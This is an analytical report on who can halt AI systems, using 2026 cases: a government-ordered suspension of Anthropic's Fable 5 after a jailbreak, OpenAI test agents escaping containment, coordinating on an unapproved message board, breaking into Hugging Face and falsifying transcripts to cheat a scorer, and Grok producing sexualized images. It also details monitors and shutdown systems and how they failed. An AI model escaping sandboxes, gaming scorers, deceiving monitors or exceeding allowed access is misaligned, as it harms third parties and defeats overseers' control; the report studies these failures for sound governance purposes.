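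The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, as Perez notes, though reporters have seen the letter. The executive order signed days earlier did not provide a legal basis either. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground". Without a published legal basis, other developers cannot tell what would expose them to a similar order.

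### Whether the evidence justified a halt

The officials' case drew partly on Anthropic's own warnings. In April, the company had judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. A senior White House official told POLITICO that officials who had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb were baffled when he would not take it offline to fix a known vulnerability. Another official said the White House had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". When Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same things, an administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

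Anthropic objected that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that nobody had shown it a case that led to harm, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a fair and transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

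After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. These results supported Anthropic's argument, and although the company had an obvious interest in them, others took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. According to the New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, even some officials thought the report was misleading because OpenAI's best model had the same capabilities.

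The finding itself, then, seems to have posed little danger. Officials could still reasonably worry about what it implied, since a filter that misses one request might miss a worse one. Anthropic's answer was that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a minor bypass would reach only that outer margin. On Friday afternoon the two sides had no shared test for deciding between these readings. Anthropic later acknowledged that the industry had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score a jailbreak on four points:

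- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could discover it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the scale's first criterion. Such a scale could be used to decide when to halt a model, though it would also bind the companies drafting it.

Critics objected to the order's effects as well as the evidence for it. In an open letter quoted in Sy and Hudgins's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, dozens of researchers and technology workers accused the government of taking the best models away from defenders. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called it absurd to allow exports of AI chips to China while denying leading models to Canadians with US green cards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable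 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, developers' flagship products can be suspended with little notice.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the order. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem and that "Dario refused", which a person briefed on the conversations disputed. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with parts of both cases. He thought the White House needs the power to demand a model's withdrawal, with some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He also thought there had been no real jailbreak. These views are consistent if a company should first comply with an urgent request and then contest the evidence, but that approach is easier to accept when the halt is likely to be short.

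### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks had stalled. A US official told Axios that the company maintained it had already fixed the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, said its changes were not good enough. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

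The models came back in stages, starting on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised access through the AWS, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Fable 5 was working on Amazon's service the same day.

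Perez observes that this return was staged and depended on evidence, and that existing rules on halting AI include almost nothing about how to restart a system. That omission can also affect whether a company agrees to halt. Had Amodei agreed to a voluntary pause on Friday afternoon, no rule would have specified what Anthropic had to prove to end it, or to whom.

### Who could have acted earlier

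| Stage | Who had the evidence | Who had authority | Who had capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 11, before Jassy's call | Amazon, then Anthropic | Anthropic; Amazon's right to act alone is unclear | Anthropic on its own services; AWS on Bedrock |
| June 12, before the letter | Also the White House, which Anthropic says gave no details | Anthropic; officials had made a demand but issued no order | The same companies |
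| June 12, after the letter | The same parties | The Commerce Department, by its own reading of export law | Anthropic and its cloud hosts, but only by cutting off everyone |
| June 13 to July 1 | Anthropic, Amazon, CAISI and the NSA | The Commerce Department, which had to approve the return | Anthropic and its cloud hosts |

Anthropic knew that the decision was its own and kept the models running because it thought the evidence too weak, so diffusion of responsibility does not explain its conduct. Naming the company as the duty-holder would have changed nothing that afternoon. The halt happened because another body claimed the power to overrule Anthropic. That made the halt fast, but its speed is not evidence that the decision to halt was right.

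Amazon's position is harder to judge. AWS offered Fable 5 through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operated, and through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for running models from various developers (AWS, 2026). At 9:26 p.m. on June 12, AWS posted a notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". AWS evidently could revoke access, so Amazon could have suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock as soon as its researchers found the bypass.

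Herrera and Nolan, POLITICO and Axios don't explain why Amazon did not suspend Fable 5 itself. Its contract with Anthropic may not have allowed it to act alone, or it may not have wanted to cut off its own customers. It may have seen little point, because Fable 5 would have remained available from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and because Jassy thought every leading model had the same problem. Amazon may not have considered the finding serious enough for a suspension. Or it may have left the decision to Anthropic and the government after telling them, which would be diffusion of responsibility. Nothing Amazon has said publicly favors any one of these explanations.

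## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the Fable 5 dispute, everyone involved knew which company could withdraw the model. A month later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The company did not know who was running the agents, and the developer running them did not know they were attacking anyone.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

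Agents stuck on such tasks found ways to reach one another and the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. OpenAI said in an August 26 technical report that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

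Almost all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI. The company set the dates that METR and Redwood Research could examine, and its response to the incident was outside their scope. But the technical report admits several missed warnings, which makes it more believable than an account in which everything went well.

### What each party knew and did

| Date in 2026 | Party | What it knew | What it could halt | What it did |
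|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using a message board, and some agents had forbidden internet access | OpenAI's training runs | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a hacking test were misusing an internal service | The test | Advised that stopping it was not required |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI's security staff | Agents had taken administrator control of that service | The service and the tests | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
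| July 9–13 | Modal, a cloud host | No date given in OpenAI's account | A customer's application that the agents had taken over | No halt appears in OpenAI's timeline |
| July 11–16 | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, source unknown | Its own servers and credentials | Removed the intruders, replaced credentials and told law enforcement |
| By July 16 | US law enforcement | Hugging Face's report, which could not name the developer | No system it could yet identify | No halt reported |
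| July 19 | OpenAI | A test was causing unusual activity inside its network | The test | Began stopping it about five and a half hours after the alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were probably investigating the same incident | OpenAI could halt the agents | OpenAI blocked new runs of the test |
| July 21 | EU authorities | OpenAI's public notice, if they had not heard earlier | Little that OpenAI was not already stopping | No order appears in OpenAI's account |

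Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and canceled stolen credentials, but it could not switch the agents off. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a hosted model or one with published weights. The model's developer could have halted it only if it was hosted.

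Safeguards on other companies' models also slowed the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, the models' filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, which it ran on its own machines.

Hugging Face may not have ended the attack on its own. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons it could not determine, and that activity on the message board fell sharply toward the end of July 13. Some agents may have stopped because their test was over. Removing the agents from Hugging Face also did not protect OpenAI. Between July 13 and 19, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

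The two companies nearly identified the source of the attack earlier. On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It also reported that its own investigation had found the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed that name. If it was before July 17, a more detailed conversation that day might have identified the source while the agents were still active.

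### Waiting and not knowing

During the attack, OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop its systems but had not noticed the attack. Hugging Face had neither, so nobody who could have halted the agents was waiting for someone else to do it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI learned what had happened only after the attack was over, which fits OpenAI's own timeline. A duty to halt dangerous agents would not have helped on July 11 without a duty to monitor them as well.

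On June 27, by contrast, the responders had the authority and capacity to stop the run but waited. They had traced a monitoring alert to the test and understood that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. There is no sign that the staff expected anyone else to act, and they seem to have judged the behavior tolerable in a test designed to make models hack.

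A halt that day might not have prevented the attack. The agents that entered Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after July 7, so ending one run in June would not have stopped them. A longer suspension might have, if OpenAI had used it to find out how the agents were communicating. OpenAI had a second chance after July 5, when it took the damaged service offline, but it fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within two days. The firm already had evidence for a longer halt, because another team had seen agents using the message board in May, but the leaders who decided on the restart did not know the board was important.

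OpenAI was also slow to act once it knew something was wrong. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down every job using the family of research models involved, but on July 29 it found another version still running. Even a developer that owns the models and controls the machines may need several days to confirm that a shutdown is complete.

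### Whether anyone had to be told

Hugging Face said it would contact affected customers and partners as required. It went to law enforcement before it knew the source of the intrusion, and The Decoder reports that it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. Data breach laws generally require notice when personal information is exposed. These laws deal with whose data an intruder reached, so a notice would not necessarily inform a regulator that a developer had lost control of its agents.

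California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to covering the incident. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt here. But even without an injury, the act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

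The case for reporting under that provision is fairly strong. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The case against reporting is that the falsifications were small and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is arguably not one of the developer's safety controls. The act keeps these reports confidential, so the lack of a public report does not show that none was filed. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 2027.

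The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It excludes models used only for research before they go on the market, which seems to exempt the model that drove the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exempt because OpenAI was already selling it, although the agents ran a test configuration. The act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into a model-sharing platform fits that list poorly. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers is broader. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a separate deadline for reporting them.

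OpenAI's reading of the two laws does not entirely exclude internal models. Its governance framework applies the company's risk procedures to released models and, "in some cases internally", when the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The July incident fits that description well. But a company can assess a risk under its own procedures without accepting that the law requires it to report the incident.

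A related dispute is whether the incident should have triggered a halt to development. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until adequate safeguards are specified. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may already have reached that level, because the policy's description of Critical hacking ability includes attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The promise is voluntary, but Fortune notes that the EU act requires leading developers to adopt such a policy. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might be at the Critical level.

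Later disclosures suggest that the legal uncertainty has practical effects. In June another OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. After a further incident at a German wiki forum, TechRadar quoted the company as saying that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, or behavior the developer did not intend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also said, after the July attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The July attack prompted a Senate investigation and the AI Kill Switch Act.

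### The failed shutdown in September

OpenAI first responded by making a halt the default when staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Its most severe alerts now page responders at any hour, who may end the experiment. The company says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the July agents more than a day before they entered Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because OpenAI had already used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing such behavior.

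The new arrangements were tested on September 20, when an internal research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

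This time detection worked, and OpenAI had the authority to stop its own run. The automatic shutdown failed for lack of capacity, but staff were still able to stop the run manually. The 30-minute rule should have led to a pause much sooner, unless staff had reason to think the alarm was false. TechSpot does not explain the delay. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic system had already dealt with it. That would resemble diffusion of responsibility, except that the person would have been relying on software rather than on another bystander.

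OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until October 1. This pause was broader than the one in August, which had stopped some training for two weeks. OpenAI would end it only after confirming that its fixes worked and completing further tests that simulated attacks. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one. No outside body had ordered the pause or had to approve the restart.

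### Who can give the order

In November OpenAI explained how Control Room, its system for halting jobs, works. To halt a job, a person or an automated system sends Control Room the job's identifier, and the job's next request for model output fails. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, 2026). Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

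Control Room should make running jobs faster to find, which would have helped in July. It does little to help people act sooner on a warning, which took them hours in both July and September.

The order can come from software or staff. Phoenix reports that OpenAI's monitoring models can either raise an alert or pause a job, depending on the risk. Under the August procedure, the responders paged by an alert can also give the order. They may come from the safety, security and research teams, so each could assume that another will act. The 30-minute rule reduces that risk, and OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered. In August it still listed "decision rights" among the matters to clarify, including who may pause an activity and who may approve its resumption.

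OpenAI has also added decision points before any emergency. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may continue. The burden would fall on the team that wants to proceed, but OpenAI would still make the decision. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices.

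### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders gained a view of this work in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to subvert their own controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

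OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot's access is more limited (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

The agreements set rules for the scope of the work, disputes and publication, but they do not give the assessors the power to halt a model. The assessors can publish their findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo has also secured the right to describe the limits on its work. Publication may influence whether OpenAI continues a line of research over the following months, but it would be far too slow to stop an attack like the one in July, which lasted about three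 days. An assessor who saw such an attack begin would have to rely on OpenAI's staff to stop it after alerting them.

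## Grok's sexualized images and the mismatch between each party's reasons to halt

In June 2026 the parties disagreed about the danger, and in July the only company able to end it had not noticed it. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had earlier caused harm that anyone could see. From late December 2025, people on X, the social network that xAI also owned, asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results. Prompts as simple as "put her in a bikini" were enough, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. Several governments and X responded within a month, but on different triggers, meaning the conditions or evidence that permit or oblige a party to halt a system.

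### What each party did and the test it applied

| Date in 2026 | Party | Action | Test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | Possible breach of EU platform law | Little at this stage |
| January 9 | X | Limited image generation to paying subscribers | Its own judgment | None fixed |
| January 9 | Three US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps | The app stores' own rules | Examples of banned content |
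| January 10 and 11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Whether its controls could prevent sexual deepfakes | Examples showing that they could not |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the UK regulator | Opened a formal investigation | Whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act | X's risk assessments and its record of removing content |
| January 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation | Whether xAI had broken state law | Proof of a violation |
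| January 14 | X | Announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people | Its own judgment | None fixed |
| January 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation | Whether X had met its duties under EU platform law | X's risk assessments and safeguards |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to cut off access to Grok, about two weeks after the images began to spread. An AP story reposted by the blog plawiuk (2026) reports that regulators there thought the existing controls could not prevent fake pornography. They could judge that from images already in circulation, without seeing X's internal records. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok for harmless purposes, but each applied in only one country, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) notes that they were temporary.

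Ofcom moved almost as quickly, but its aim was to establish whether X had broken the law. It demanded an explanation from X in early January, found the reply unsatisfactory and opened its investigation on January 12, according to the law firm analysis Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. To find a breach, Ofcom has to examine how X behaved as well as what Grok produced. One issue listed in SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Ofcom must also consider whether X removed illegal content quickly once it knew about it. When X restricted Grok, Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued investigating, because restrictions made in January could not settle whether X had broken the law in December.

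Ofcom had a faster option. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, told the BBC that it could immediately ask a court to block X in Britain, though only in "rare circumstances" and in response to a continuing problem, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. Such an order would have blocked the whole social network because of one feature.

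Apple and Google controlled only the distribution of the apps. Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján argued that X and Grok broke the stores' rules, but both stores still carried the apps when X restricted the feature five days later. Removal would have kept new users from downloading the apps, but existing users and anyone with a web browser could still have used the feature. In India, X removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after government complaints, according to Storyboard18, but this did not stop the tool from making more images.

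X and xAI had the authority and ability to stop the images throughout, and neither had to wait for the other because one company owned both the model and the platform. The British prime minister's office objected that the January 9 limit turned unlawful images "into a premium service", but said it also proved X could act quickly when it wanted to, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. X announced a broader restriction on January 14, hours after California announced its investigation. The timing suggests that legal pressure mattered, but so many governments were pressing X by then that California can't be given sole credit. As Ofcom described it, the restriction covered only the Grok account on X, although people could also reach Grok through its own app and website.

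### Who pointed to whom

Several parties publicly named someone else as responsible. On January 3 Musk put the responsibility on users, writing that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The senators expected Apple and Google to act, and the British government expected X to. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, said of the technology companies, "If they don't act, we will."

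Her statement resembles diffusion of responsibility, but it could also have reduced it by establishing that the companies should act first and the Commission second. In the volunteer's dilemma, players fail when they cannot tell who should act. But she set no deadline for the companies, so nobody could tell when the Commission would act. On January 14, the Commission was still promising to "carefully assess" X's changes, the German broadcaster DW reported.

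None of these statements shows that a party held back because it expected another to act. The parties acted at different times mostly because they had to meet different tests. A government that only has to decide whether a safeguard is failing can act on a few images, while one that has to prove a breach of duty needs company records. X's delay is the hardest to excuse because it needed no proof to act.

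### Capability thresholds in developers' policies

Leading AI developers have written their own triggers, but for much larger dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Sexualized images, even in large numbers, would fall far below that threshold. These policies also depend mostly on what a model can do, so a trigger can be met before anyone has been harmed.

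OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computer systems, until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Read literally, its promise to halt development could end once it has written an adequate standard for those safeguards, although a separate rule requires the safeguards themselves to be sufficient. Both levels apply to decisions to develop and release a model, and neither identifies an event after release that would oblige OpenAI to withdraw it.

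Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, covers deployed models more directly. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report on all its publicly available models and explain whether their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. But no finding automatically requires Anthropic to withdraw a model, and the reports would be too infrequent to help much during a three-day attack.

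Anthropic's policy contains a few conditional commitments to delay. One applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic must match their precautions. In other circumstances it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the choice to the company.

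Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This is the case described earlier, in which a firm that acts alone takes the loss and achieves little.

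The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company body must approve the safety argument for a model at one of these levels before general release. After release, Google updates that argument as it learns more and may strengthen the safeguards. But the policy, like Anthropic's, sets no condition under which the company must switch off a running model.

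A newer kind of trigger does apply to running models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the reasoning and actions of the company's Astra models while customers use them. If a monitor detects what may be an unauthorized action, it stops that task but not the whole model. Customers in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, while a task running through another company's software ends. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

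### A threshold that OpenAI could not read

The Astra models also show how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be.

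On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert judgment. This was weaker than a finding that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI needed another 25 days to decide.

OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate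 trials led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a file. On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating.

During those weeks OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let others continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown required by the framework, but the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI could reply that it needed to stop only until it had set adequate standards, and that it had tightened its controls at once. It restarted its largest paused training run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. In the same announcement it judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, and Astra went on sale that autumn.

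OpenAI deserves credit for acting on its doubts instead of waiting for the tests to finish before halting any work. But it also decided for itself how much doubt justified a halt and how much work to stop. By then it had already begun revising the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic had the same difficulty in February. It judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It chose to write the risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. This is sensible when the duty is to produce a document, but a duty to stop a model would be a much greater burden, because as models improve, a company may never again be able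 to rule out that they are dangerous.

### Cloud hosts' terms and incident laws

Cloud hosts have broader reasons to halt a model, and these apply to anything running on their machines. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets AWS suspend a customer immediately, with notice, if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon's acceptable use policy prohibits, among other things, illegal activity, attacks on other computer systems and content that promotes child sexual exploitation, and it lets Amazon disable anything that violates it.

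Amazon can therefore suspend a customer based on its own assessment, without a court order or a capability measurement. But the terms don't require it to do so, and an outsider harmed by a customer's agent could not use them to demand a suspension. A developer that rents billions of dollars' worth of computing may also have negotiated narrower grounds for suspension. The terms cover customers who rent Amazon's machines, so they do not settle whether Amazon could have withdrawn Fable 5 from its own service without Anthropic's consent.

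California's SB 53, the transparency act that may have covered the July attack, requires reporting of any "critical safety incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the act's definition of the term, which has four parts. Two of the parts, on loss of control and on deceiving the developer, were discussed earlier in connection with the July attack. The other two cover unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

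SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, in the middle of the Grok episode, but the images fit none of the four kinds of incident that it requires developers to report. Of the four, only the one on deception can apply before any harm is done. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a far higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the final version adopts California's definition. It allows only 72 hours for a report, however. Neither definition requires the developer to halt anything. Laws in the EU, South Korea, Vietnam and China have their own triggers, as does the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

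### One incident under all the triggers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is "dangerously unclear" when a halt to an AI system is justified. An invented case shows how the existing triggers would combine. A delivery company uses a hosted model as an agent to tidy up its records. The agent finds an unknown flaw in a hospital group's ordering system, breaks in and disables the system for six hours, though nobody is hurt. It also edits its activity log so that the developer's monitor misses the break-in. The cloud host's staff notice the unusual traffic first, while the agent is still running.

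| Party and trigger | Does the incident meet it? | Must halt the agent | May halt the agent | Must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery company, its own judgment | It decides | No | Yes | No |
| Developer with Anthropic's policy | It decides whether the risk is still justified | No | Yes | In its next risk report |
| Developer with OpenAI's framework | Only if the attack shows Critical ability | No, but it must halt further development if so | Yes | No |
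| Developer with Google DeepMind's framework | Only if the attack shows a critical capability level | No | Yes | No |
| Developer with monitors like Astra's | Yes, but the agent fooled the monitor | The automatic stop fails | Yes, by hand | No |
| Cloud host, standard terms | Yes, as a security risk to others | No | Yes | No |
| Developer under SB 53 | Arguably, because of the edited log | No | Yes | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
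| Developer under the RAISE Act, from 2027 | Arguably, for the same reason | No | Yes | Within 72 hours |
| Regulator able to block a service, as Indonesia did | It decides | No | Yes, within its own country | No |
| App store, its own rules | Only if it distributes the agent | No | It can only stop new downloads | No |
| Ofcom, illegal content duties | No | No | No | No |

Any of the three parties could stop the agent at once, but none of these triggers requires them to. This is a volunteer's dilemma, made worse because the host has the evidence and may assume that the developer has it too. The only mandatory halt in the table applies to future development, so it would leave the agent inside the hospital's system.

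### Vague and precise triggers

A trigger that names specific dangers will miss those its drafters did not foresee. If the agent in the example had left its log alone, the hospital would have suffered the same damage, but SB 53 would probably not have required a report. The cloud host could act in either case because its right to respond to a "security risk" is loosely worded. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it similarly warned that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. It has since concluded that a fixed list of controls for future models is "overly rigid".

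Vagueness is also easier to accept when a mistake is easy to reverse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's High threshold for hacking as rather vague, but treats misuse of hosted models as less of a concern, because someone would probably notice small abuses first and the company could then withdraw the model. The July attack is a reason for caution about relying on early detection, since 700 agents joined it before OpenAI noticed anything.

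A precise trigger is useful mainly because outsiders can tell when a company has ignored it. It also commits the company before it knows how much money a halt would cost. Critics of Anthropic's 2026 policy thought the company had given up both advantages. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was now relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself, although he respected its honesty in admitting the change. A commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* online insisted that the old text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and called the move to conditional commitments "massive".

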